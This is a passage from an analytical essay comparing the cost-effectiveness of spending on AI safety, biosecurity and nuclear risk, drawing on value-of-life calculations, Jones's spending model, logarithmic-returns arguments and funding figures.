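This is closer to the decision a donor faces, but somebody still has to estimate how much risk each kind of work removes. A single score can also hide large differences within a fund, as the average for the $250 billion health programme could.

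Donor Compass users answer questions before they get suggestions on where to give. One reader of *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* liked the tool but thought the simple version had too few questions for users to feel properly consulted.

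## Spending by governments and whole economies

Rethink Priorities compares existential risk work with malaria nets. Governments can also compare it with safer roads and cleaner air, because they already put a price on preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys or from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

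### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this test to a ten-year package of US government measures. Although they wrote the chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), they give future generations no weight in the main argument, because a government that gave them overwhelming weight would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this.

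| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the 2023 US budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures, such as arms control and taking missiles off high alert | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

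The total is $319.6 billion, rounded up to "less than $400 billion". About 94% of it is for pandemics. The AI budget works out at $1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026.

They claim that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points (10 bp) over the decade. They use Ord's estimates to put the risk from the three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

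To defend the claim, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence. They admit that a full defence would take more space than they had. Their own best guess is 50 bp, or five in 1,000.

The test uses cautious inputs. With a world population of less than 9 billion, an American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so 0.1 percentage points becomes roughly 0.055. They take $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and assume that the government pays everything at once but gets the benefit ten years later, discounted at 7% a year:

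0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans alive today. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

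A 10 bp reduction for $400 billion is 0.025 bp per billion dollars, or $40 billion per basis point. Their best guess gives 0.125 bp per billion, or $8 billion per basis point. These figures measure catastrophe risk, and how much of it is existential depends on which catastrophe the package prevents. Ord puts full-scale nuclear war at 5% this century but existential risk from it at 0.1%, a fiftieth as much. If the whole reduction came from nuclear war, the 0.025 bp would include only 0.0005 bp of existential risk. If it came from all three sources in proportion to Ord's estimates, it would include about 0.018 bp.

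Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't rely on estimates of unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, a risk of 1% a year. Cutting that risk to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion. The one-fifth reduction is still a guess about how much the measures would reduce the risk.

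### Jones's model of spending on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers what share of its income a country should spend on reducing that risk. He reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

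These figures show how much it would be worth to remove a risk, but not how much risk the money removes. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (an "oom" is an order of magnitude) noticed the gap in a summary of the paper and asked what Jones had assumed. His formula can be written as:

risk after spending = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]

δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, 1% in his baseline. φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, set at half. The country spends a share s of its GDP each year for T years, set at ten, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Total spending, measured in years of GDP, is therefore s × T.

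The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets it at 0.5 in his baseline, a value he doesn't derive from any study of AI safety work. According to his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In his simulations, ξ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.99.

The model then picks the share at which giving up a little more consumption would cost as much as the extra safety is worth. The results for different values of ξ, with everything else at the baseline, are:

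| ξ | Best share of GDP per year | Removable risk eliminated | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |

When ξ is 0.2, spending 7.2% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 0.72 years of GDP, which leaves 85% of the removable risk (0.8^0.72 ≈ 0.85). When ξ is 0.8, the country spends 1.25 years of GDP, which leaves only 13% (0.2^1.25 ≈ 0.13). The best share of GDP to spend is lower at 0.8 than at 0.5 because more effective spending leaves less risk for further spending to remove.

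The best share is zero when ξ is below about 0.15. Under Jones's rule of thumb, the country should spend nothing if ξ × T × 0.6 is less than one, where 0.6 is roughly the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk. The product is 3 at the baseline, and it falls to 0.6 if any one of ξ, the risk and its removable share is five times smaller.

He ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The best share of GDP to spend was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% in 65.1%, with an average of 8.1%. The average is high because the share can't fall below zero and averages about 12% in the runs where it is positive. This average isn't quite a recommendation, because a government that doesn't know ξ has to choose one share for all the possibilities, and the best single choice may not equal the average of the best choices.

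### A problem with the cost side

The model's optimal spending shares look too high given its own value of life. In the baseline, the country spends 1.58 years of income. That is about $88,000 per person, even using the lower of Jones's income measures, $56,000 of consumption per person. The spending cuts each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

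The likely explanation is that the calculation credits ten years of spending with reducing the risk but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. Subtracting all ten years makes the best share zero at the baseline, and it stays at zero until ξ reaches about 0.8. The 8.1% average would fall too, but working out how far would require new simulations. The published chapter's abstract still says that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, and in an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put that at more than $310 billion.

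Even if these shares are wrong, his argument for spending more may still hold, because his assumptions about effectiveness are extremely pessimistic by this field's standards. US GDP is about $31 trillion. Spending that much to remove 25 basis points (bp) of risk costs $1.2 trillion per basis point, or 0.0008 bp per billion dollars. The first dollars are slightly more effective, at about $900 billion per basis point. Even if every input takes the most favourable value in his main simulations, the first basis point costs about $34 billion, ten times Sempere's limit for a civilisation-wide effort.

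At $10 million per life, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (bp) is worth $340 billion to 340 million Americans. Jones ended his slides by saying that spending $100 billion was easy to justify. To be worth its cost, that spending would have to reduce the risk by about 0.3 bp, but at his baseline effectiveness it would reduce it by only 0.11 bp. At Habryka's figure of $1 billion per basis point, a 0.3 bp reduction would cost $300 million, so the $100 billion could be more than 300 times less effective than that and still be worth spending.

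Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, argues that most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast companies develop it. If a safety rule delays useful technology, that delay is a loss, but the model includes only the money spent. He also wonders what exactly the spending would achieve, whereas during the pandemic people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent.

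### How AI Impacts reached its range

In 2016, AI Impacts wanted to estimate the cost of reducing the risk from superintelligent AI, but it had little information. It used asteroids and climate change as stand-ins because it could find figures for them. Its range of $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year to reduce extinction risk by one basis point therefore includes no estimate for AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

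| Measure | Cost per year | Risk removed, 2015–2100 | Yearly cost, scaled to one bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | $250 million | 0.0043 bp | $58 billion |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.88 bp | $1.3–3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 billion | 0.88 bp | $1.1–11.4 billion |

Both ends of the range are based on estimates for climate change. One study put the chance of at least 6°C of warming at 11% if greenhouse gases reach 700 parts per million, and at 1.2% if they reach only 500. Another group guessed that climate change had a 0.01% chance of causing a nearly total catastrophe over 200 years. AI Impacts assumed that this risk would fall in the same proportion as the chance of 6°C of warming, a reduction of 0.88 bp. The top of the range is the cost of achieving that reduction by cutting emissions, at 1% to 2% of world GDP. The bottom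 is the lowest cost of geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet), assuming it reduces the risk by the same amount.

The range is wide only because cutting emissions costs much more than geoengineering. It doesn't include uncertainty about the risk or the share of it removed. If the 0.01% figure should have been 0.1%, both ends would be a tenth as high. The low end also leaves out the dangers of geoengineering, and the high end counts the whole cost of cutting emissions as spending on extinction risk, although most of the benefit would come from avoiding ordinary climate damage.

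In the table, these costs continue for 86 years. Without discounting, reducing existential risk by one basis point costs from almost $100 billion to about $300 trillion, or 0.01 to 0.000003 bp per billion dollars.

### How much room the value of life leaves

Shulman and Thornley estimate a benefit of $646 billion from reducing catastrophe risk by 10 basis points, which means that the US government should pay up to about $65 billion per basis point. With their less cautious inputs, the limit is about $161 billion. The table lists these limits alongside the estimated costs, though the costs cover different kinds of catastrophe and different time periods.

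| | Price of one bp |
|---|---|
| Linch's 2021 prices | $100 million–$1 billion |
| The government package | $8–40 billion |
| **Most the US should pay, cautious inputs** | **$65 billion** |
| AI Impacts' range, bottom | almost $100 billion |
| The $250 billion biosecurity programme, at best | $125 billion |
| **Most the US should pay, less cautious inputs** | **$161 billion** |
| Jones's baseline, first dollars | $900 billion |
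| AI Impacts' range, top | $300 trillion |

A project estimated to cost $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction could be 65 times less cost-effective than estimated and still be worth funding for its benefits to Americans alone. At $100 million per basis point, it could be 650 times less cost-effective. A government can therefore justify spending more on such projects even if it has only a vague idea of how tractable they are. But it can't assume that hundreds of billions of dollars would reduce risk at the same low cost, because the best projects would run out long before that.

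The other estimates in the table leave a smaller margin. AI Impacts estimated only costs and planned a separate article on the benefits, which it expected to exceed the costs by many orders of magnitude because of humanity's enormous potential future. If only present American lives count, the low end of its cost range fails the cautious test but passes the other, and the high end fails both by a factor of more than a thousand. Counting everyone else alive today would help, but justifying the high end as a way to prevent extinction requires valuing future generations too.

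The limits also assume that a country values avoiding extinction at the total value of its citizens' lives. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, checks this against spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, to reduce by 12 in a million the chance that an impact kills its population within ten years. That implies about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value in Jones's model. At that value, the cautious limit drops from $65 billion to about $7 billion per basis point, and the government package costs more than the limit allows even on its authors' best guess.

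Chevalier suggests several possible reasons. People may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of the deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, because preventing extinction benefits every country. Shulman and Thornley see these shared benefits as an opportunity. On their cautious inputs, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 10 bp is too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be a bargain for a group of countries that share the cost.

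### Why a passing grade doesn't rank the causes

Shulman and Thornley don't need to rank AI, biosecurity and nuclear work, because they want the government to fund everything that passes a cost-benefit test. They give a single figure for the whole package, a risk reduction of 10 basis points. The next table shows how much risk each part would have to remove to pass on its own at $65 billion per basis point, with Ord's risk estimates spread evenly over the century.

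| Part | Cost | Risk this decade | Needed to pass | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $10 billion | 105 bp | 0.15 bp | 0.15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 51 bp | 0.15 bp | 0.3% |
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 30 bp | 4.6 bp | 15% |

The pandemic part has by far the hardest target to meet, because it is so expensive and because Ord's estimate leaves out pandemics that kill billions without being existential. But a part with an easier target isn't necessarily better value. The AI part might remove 0.2 bp of risk and barely meet its target, while the nuclear part removed 5 bp, 25 times as much, for the same money. The reverse is just as consistent with the calculation. A donor with $10 million needs to know which is better value, while a government that funds both does not.

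The ranking can also change depending on which kind of harm is counted. If the AI and nuclear parts each removed exactly 0.15 bp of catastrophe risk, they would be equally good at saving lives, but on Ord's figures the AI part would remove fifty times as much existential risk. Shulman and Thornley accept that someone who cares mainly about the long-run future would move some money from nuclear work to AI and pandemics. Such a person might also pay for refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild. Refuges do poorly when judged by lives saved, because most people alive would still die.

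*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* shows the same reversal using forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. It estimates how much removing 1% of each risk up to 2100 would be worth to the US government, at $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

| Kind of harm | Pandemics | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | $5.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.0 billion |
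| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | $0.3 billion | $10.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

Nuclear war ranks first in one row of the table and AI in the other. Neither ranking shows where to give, because the table is based on the same 1% cut in risk for every cause and leaves out what each cut would cost. If removing 1% of nuclear risk cost $100 million and removing 1% of AI risk cost $1 billion, nuclear work would be the better buy in both rows.

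Estimating each project's effect may not be enough to rank them, because one project, such as diplomacy, can leave less risk for another, such as a food programme, to remove. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research and better monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. The first one the government funds would remove half a percentage point, and the second would remove only a quarter of a point.

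## Ranking causes without estimating tractability directly

A donor can rank AI, biosecurity and nuclear work without estimating what each project achieves by comparing how much money each cause already gets. If the first dollars spent on any problem do the most good, causes with less money should offer better value. Another method leaves tractability out by assuming governments have already divided their own money sensibly.

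### Why the next dollar might depend on the last one

The spending method relies on logarithmic returns, the assumption in the resilient foods model that every doubling of spending removes the same share of a problem. Doubling $1 billion costs ten times as much as doubling $100 million, so the effect of the next dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already spent:

bp per billion for the next dollar = 14,400 × risk × share removed per doubling ÷ billions spent so far

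The 14,400 is 10,000 basis points divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If the risk is 10%, $2 billion has been spent so far and each doubling of spending removes a tenth of the risk, the next dollar reduces risk at a rate of 72 basis points per billion dollars. If the share removed per doubling is the same for every cause, it cancels out when causes are compared, and a donor can rank them using only their risks and the spending so far.

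Owen Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption in a series of posts for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He considers a one-off problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, that some unknown amount of money would solve and any smaller amount would not. If nobody knows the required amount even to within a factor of ten, it is about as likely to lie between $100 million and $200 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. Each doubling then has the same chance of reaching it:

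chance of success by the time z is spent = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Here x is the smallest amount that could plausibly solve the problem and y is the largest. If x is $10 million and y is $100 billion, there are about 13.3 doublings between them, and each has a 7.5% chance of success. If the field has already spent $1 billion without success, about 6.6 doublings remain, and the chance for each rises to 15%. But the next doubling costs $1 billion, compared with $10 million for the first.

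The chances in this argument are equal only because the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Anyone who knows something about that difficulty should use that knowledge instead.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, makes a separate argument about whole fields, which contain many problems of varying difficulty. People tend to solve the easier problems first, so progress slows even when they have complete information. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns. Nicholas Rescher had already found the same pattern in major scientific discoveries. However, one study that Cotton-Barratt cites found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number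 of contributors, a much gentler slowdown.

All of this evidence is about things people can count, such as drugs and discoveries. A field's output of papers could grow logarithmically while its effect on existential risk followed a different curve.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

Causes differ in tractability, so the method needs some limit on how much it varies. Kwa (2022) proposes one in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. In his example, Amy thinks cause A is 300 times as large as cause B, and Bernard replies that A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks Bernard is making a much stronger claim than he realises. A 300-fold difference in size is plausible, because Kwa notes that many AI alignment researchers put existential risk from AI at around 30%, which is 300 times Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war.

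Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare among those that are large and neglected. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have a 10% chance of being solved. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that on most problems that have a solution, including starting a colony on Mars. Most problems therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

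The claim holds only if returns are roughly logarithmic, the problem has a solution and someone has a plan for solving it. A commenter asked whether this assumed the conclusion. Kwa replied that he had assumed only that a problem's tractability doesn't change much with the resources already spent on it, and that the conclusion followed from that.

Another commenter applied the idea to mathematics. A student might need 10 hours to multiply two enormous numbers by hand, 3,000 to learn enough to answer an ordinary research question and 100,000 to produce a result far ahead of its time. The full range is a factor of 10,000, but it shrinks to about 100 without the easy problems. The hundredfold range may therefore depend partly on which tasks people count as problems.

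Even if Kwa is right, a factor of 100 leaves a wide range. In the earlier example, with $2 billion already spent on a 10% risk, it runs from 7 to 720 bp per billion. The hand calculation from Sempere's inputs gave 17 bp per billion, which would mean removing about 2.4% of the risk per doubling of spending.

### What each cause gets

AI safety has the best records. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. That total includes some double counting and up to $100 million from Macroscopic, a foundation that also supports animal welfare. The $250 million listed for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and by November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

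Government money for AI safety is small by comparison. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, reports that the US standards agency has $55 million for AI this year, including $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. A British fund for alignment research has over £27 million, partly from private backers. These sums bring the AI total to about $1.9 billion, excluding what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

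Philanthropic spending on biosecurity has to be estimated from partial figures. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund has made over 140 grants worth more than $260 million, or about $26 million a year if spread over a decade, though Coefficient Giving says its biosecurity grantmaking has grown recently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If all philanthropists divided their money that way, $1.85 billion for AI would correspond to about $150 million for biosecurity. The comparison below uses $100 million.

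Governments spend far more. The US government was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, which is the most usable figure, though it is old and covers only one country. Governments also spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war. The two nuclear figures in the table, $50 million and $3 billion, are placeholders, but the ranking is not very sensitive to them.

The table uses Ord's risk estimates and sets AI's score to 1.

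| | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk this century | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Philanthropy per year | $1.85 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Next dollar, counting philanthropy only | 1 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Philanthropy and government per year | $1.9 billion | $13.1 billion | $3 billion |
| Next dollar, counting both | 1 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

If only philanthropic funding counts, biosecurity ranks first, and it stays ahead of AI unless biosecurity already receives more than $555 million a year. If government funding counts too, AI scores 23 times as high as biosecurity. Nuclear work ranks last in both comparisons. It would overtake AI in the first only if it received less than $18.5 million a year from philanthropy, and biosecurity in the second only if it received less than about $440 million a year from all sources. Governments clearly spend more than that on nuclear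 work.

The right total depends on what the government money does. A dollar spent on hospital readiness uses up few of the opportunities that a donor worried about extinction would want to fund, so it shouldn't count in full. If less than about 4% of the $13 billion is as effective against existential pandemics as philanthropic money, biosecurity still ranks ahead of AI. Deciding whether the right share is 1% or 10% requires judging what the spending achieves, which the method was supposed to avoid.

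Yearly spending is also a poor substitute for total spending to date, which the formula requires. AI philanthropy more than tripled in a year. If it had tripled every year, the total to date would be about 1.5 times the latest year's spending, or $2.8 billion. A field with steady funding for twenty years would have a total of twenty times its latest year's spending. Using totals to date, biosecurity no longer ranks above AI if philanthropists have given it more than about $830 million in total, and Coefficient's fund alone accounts for $260 million.

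Kwa's range makes most of these rankings unreliable. If one cause can be up to 100 times as tractable as another, a ranking is secure only when the gap between the causes exceeds a factor of 100. When only philanthropic money is counted, the largest gap in the table is a factor of 15, between biosecurity and nuclear work. With government money included, AI leads nuclear work by a factor of about 160, but the other two gaps are well below 100. A donor who accepts every other assumption can therefore firmly conclude only that the next dollar does more in AI than in nuclear work, and only if government money is counted in full.

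### Problems that don't follow the curve

The assumption of logarithmic returns fails badly when a problem has a known minimum cost. A commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2020. Almost nobody had spent anything on it, so the formula would have rated the next dollar as extremely valuable. But going from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. The pathogen-monitoring network in Shulman and Thornley's package, at about $12 billion a year, may be similar. Adding $10 million to an empty budget would not build the network, though the money might still do good if it persuaded a government to pay for the rest.

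Other problems have no diminishing returns until they are nearly solved. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each lorry load costs about the same to remove. A stockpile of respirators for essential workers is probably closer to this than to a research field, because the second ten million masks protect about as many people as the first. For such projects, past spending does little to predict the effect of the next dollar, so a donor has to estimate that effect directly.

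A problem may also have no solution. If there is an even chance that the earlier invented problem, with a cost between $10 million and $100 billion, can't be solved at all, then $1 billion spent without success lowers the chance that it is solvable from a half to a third. The next doubling of spending then has a 5% chance of working, instead of the 15% it would have if the problem were certainly solvable. That reduction alone would leave the problem well within Kwa's range. If the initial chance that the problem was impossible were 99%, the next doubling would have less than a 0.1% chance of working, which is far outside the range.

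Kwa gives teleportation as an example of a problem with no plan of attack. The example comes from Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on teleportation because they had no way to begin. Some people would put AI alignment in this category. One commenter quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that the institute doesn't "see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If that is right, AI's score in the table could be far too high.

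Another commenter thinks neglect is a bad sign. While investigating ways to help people adapt to extreme heat, the commenter couldn't find any organisation to fund. A cause may have little money because nobody has noticed it or because those who looked found nothing worth funding, and low spending is consistent with either.

The formula also assumes that more money reduces the risk. A commenter reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, finds that almost all the AI interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If he is right, the expected share of the risk removed per doubling could be far below the bottom of Kwa's range.

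The results also depend on whether returns to spending are modelled as a logarithm or a square root. If all three fields are young, and each would have removed the same share of its risk after the same spending, the next dollar's effect is proportional to the risk divided by the square root of spending. Based on philanthropic spending alone, the next dollar would then reduce risk 1.3 times as much in biosecurity as in AI, down from 5.6 times under the logarithm.

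### Letting governments do the work

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare risks without estimating tractability or using spending figures. They assume that policymakers care only about people alive now and divide a fixed budget between risks in the way that benefits those people most. A small donor who cares equally about all generations then decides where to add money.

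If the last dollar spent on one risk saved more present lives than the last dollar spent on another, the policymakers would move money to the first. Because they fund the best opportunities first, the return on a risk falls as it receives more money. They would stop moving money when the last dollar spent on each risk saved the same number of present lives.

In an invented example, extinction would kill everyone and a lesser disaster would kill 10% of people. The last $1 million spent against extinction reduces its probability by one in ten million. To save as many present lives in expectation, the last $1 million spent against the lesser disaster must reduce that disaster's probability by ten times as much, or one in a million. If the population never recovers from the lesser disaster, every future generation is 10% smaller, and the two reductions save equally many lives overall. If it recovers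 quickly, so that the disaster eliminates only 1% of all the lives that would ever be lived, the $1 million spent against extinction saves ten times as many.

The cost of reducing each risk has disappeared from the comparison, leaving what Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio:

value of the next dollar ∝ share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction means losing 100% of both, so its ratio is always 1. An AI catastrophe, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war that each killed everyone would have the same ratio, however likely or hard to prevent they were. The ratio therefore can't rank the three causes for a donor who cares only about extinction.

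It can rank catastrophes that leave survivors, depending on how well the population recovers. Recovery makes the ratio less than 1. (Alexandrie's forum summary mistakenly says recovery makes it higher than 1.) In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land and food each, so they have more children until the losses are made up. If family size depends only on social norms, the population stays smaller by the same proportion forever, and the ratio is 1.

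The ratio also depends on the kind of disaster. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, so in standard economic models people have the same number of children, and the ratio is again 1. A pandemic leaves the factories intact, so wages rise. Parents can then afford more children but also lose more income by taking time to raise them. In one calibration, populations partly recover from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio peaks for disasters that kill around 35%. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this shows only that ratios above 1 are possible.

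Alexandrie and Eden also give an example of something other than preventing extinction that might have such lasting effects. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving the survivor an average person's share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the extra person permanently raises the population by one part in 8 billion, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion future lives, roughly 1,000 times as many as an earlier estimate for biosecurity. As a share of humanity's future, that is about 0.03 bp per billion dollars, compared with 0.00002 bp for biosecurity. But the biosecurity estimate is very pessimistic, similar to the lower ones for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme. At Habryka's price of $1 billion per basis point, reducing existential risk would be about 36 times as good as the nets and capital. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme,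 and its effect also depends on their population model holding indefinitely.

Existential catastrophes that kill few people would get very high scores if the formula counted lost potential instead of lost lives. A permanent dictatorship that killed 1% of people and destroyed 90% of humanity's potential would score 90. If the dictatorship killed nobody, policymakers who cared only about saving present lives would spend nothing to prevent it. The method wouldn't apply then, because its derivation requires them to spend something on every risk.

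### Do governments divide the money well?

The model assumes that governments divide their budget well, but the budget can be any size. Showing that governments spend too little on catastrophes is therefore not enough to refute it. Shulman and Thornley's case for a $400 billion package doesn't refute the model by itself, but it does if the same governments pay much more to save a life on the roads than the package would cost per life saved.

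Returns probably do differ between causes. The US Department of Transportation's main value for a life is about 16 times what Chevalier found the US had paid per life for asteroid defence. Her figure is an average, so the next dollar spent on asteroid defence might achieve much less. Still, a government that had equalised its returns would need some reason to stop spending on asteroid defence at such a low price per life.

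The gap between AI and biosecurity is harder to explain. If US policymakers accepted Ord's estimates, and each doubling of spending reduced either risk by the same proportion, they would spend over three times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity. Based on the 2017 health security figure, AI safety would receive about $43 billion a year, nearly 800 times the $55 million that Almeida reports. Much of the health money has other purposes, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year just to do the AI readiness work that the government's plan assigns to it.

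Governments might instead think that AI risk is tiny or that money can't reduce it. They could then be dividing their budget optimally given those beliefs, and the small AI budget would be a sign that the next dollar does little. The spending method treats the same small budget as a sign that the next dollar does a lot, so a donor can't rely on both methods.

If governments have misjudged a risk, the ratio needs a correction. Suppose they underestimate by a factor of 100 how much the next dollar spent against extinction from AI lowers its probability. AI then scores 100 instead of 1, but a donor can know this only by estimating what AI safety funding achieves.

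Two further problems would remain even if governments judged every risk correctly. First, a better vaccine programme makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics less likely at once, so governments can't balance spending on each separately. A donor who pays for the programme gets a mixture of the three ratios, which probably makes the causes look more alike. Second, policymakers who expect a foundation to pay for biosecurity may move public money elsewhere, and part of the foundation's grant would then end up funding whatever the government chooses next. Alexandrie and Eden set this possibility aside.

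## Whether tractability is more uncertain than the risks themselves

A donor who has to judge tractability must rely on the published estimates, which range from less than a millionth of a basis point (bp) to 20,000 bp per billion dollars. In the table, "elicited" means that people stated the main effects directly, and "assumed" means that the authors chose the share of the risk that the money removes. "Modelled" means that the authors multiplied several estimated inputs, at least one of which is usually a guess.

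| Cause | Estimate | bp per billion | Dollars it describes | Harm counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2021 forum answers about the best work left | 1–40 | Next | Existential | Elicited |
| All | Shulman and Thornley's government package | 0.025–0.125 | Average of $400 billion | 5 billion deaths | Assumed |
| AI | Value of the whole safety field | 0.8–560 | Average so far | Extinction | Modelled |
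| AI | AI model in the resilient foods paper | 0.2–100 | Next, after $3 billion | Existential | Modelled |
| AI | Microdoom models | 17–477 | Next or average | Existential | Modelled |
| AI | Nonprofits, on the 2026 unit | 12 | Next | Value of the future | Elicited |
| AI | Bores's campaign | 53–560 | Next | Existential | Modelled |
| AI | Rethink Priorities' megaproject | 0.2–0.6 | Average of $8–28 billion | Extinction | Assumed |
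| AI | Jones's baseline | 0.0008 | Average of a year's US GDP | Extinction | Assumed |
| Pandemics | Open Philanthropy's last dollar | at least 0.05 | Last | Existential | Modelled |
| Pandemics | Better health systems everywhere | 0.0000006–0.008 | Average of $250 billion | Extinction | Assumed |
| Pandemics | Early-detection centre | 0.4 | Average of $5 billion | Extinction | Assumed |
| Pandemics | Bunker | 0.013–50 | Whole project | Extinction | Modelled |
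| Nuclear | Resilient foods, survey version | 20–20,000 | Average of $100 million | Long-term potential | Modelled |
| Nuclear | Resilient foods, Sandberg's version | 300–8,000 | Average of $40 million | Long-term potential | Modelled |
| Nuclear | Resilient foods, Grilo's chance of extinction | 0.019 | Average of $40 million | Extinction | Modelled |
| Nuclear | Crisis network and failsafe reviews, if 1% of catastrophes become existential | 0.006–0.3 | Next $500 million | Existential | Elicited |
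| Nuclear | Lobbying to limit arsenals | 0.09 | Average | Existential | Modelled |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. The rows for the forum answers, the AI model in the resilient foods paper, the nonprofits and Bores's campaign all give the effect of the next dollar and count roughly the same harm, so a donor can compare them. The rows for the health programme, the government package and Jones's baseline each average the effect over hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They are roughly comparable with one another, but not with an estimate for a grant.

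The two higher food estimates can be compared with the AI figure from the same paper because it measures harm in the same way. The 0.019 estimate is for the same food programme, so comparing it with the two higher ones compares two opinions about nuclear winter.

Two rows being compared should also take their risk estimate from the same source. The detection centre's 0.4 is best compared with the bunker's 50, because both use the 2% survey estimate.

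### How far apart the risk estimates are

Estimates of existential risk are easier to find than estimates of how much spending reduces it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox) reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Michael Aird (2020) collected many of the same claims in a public database.

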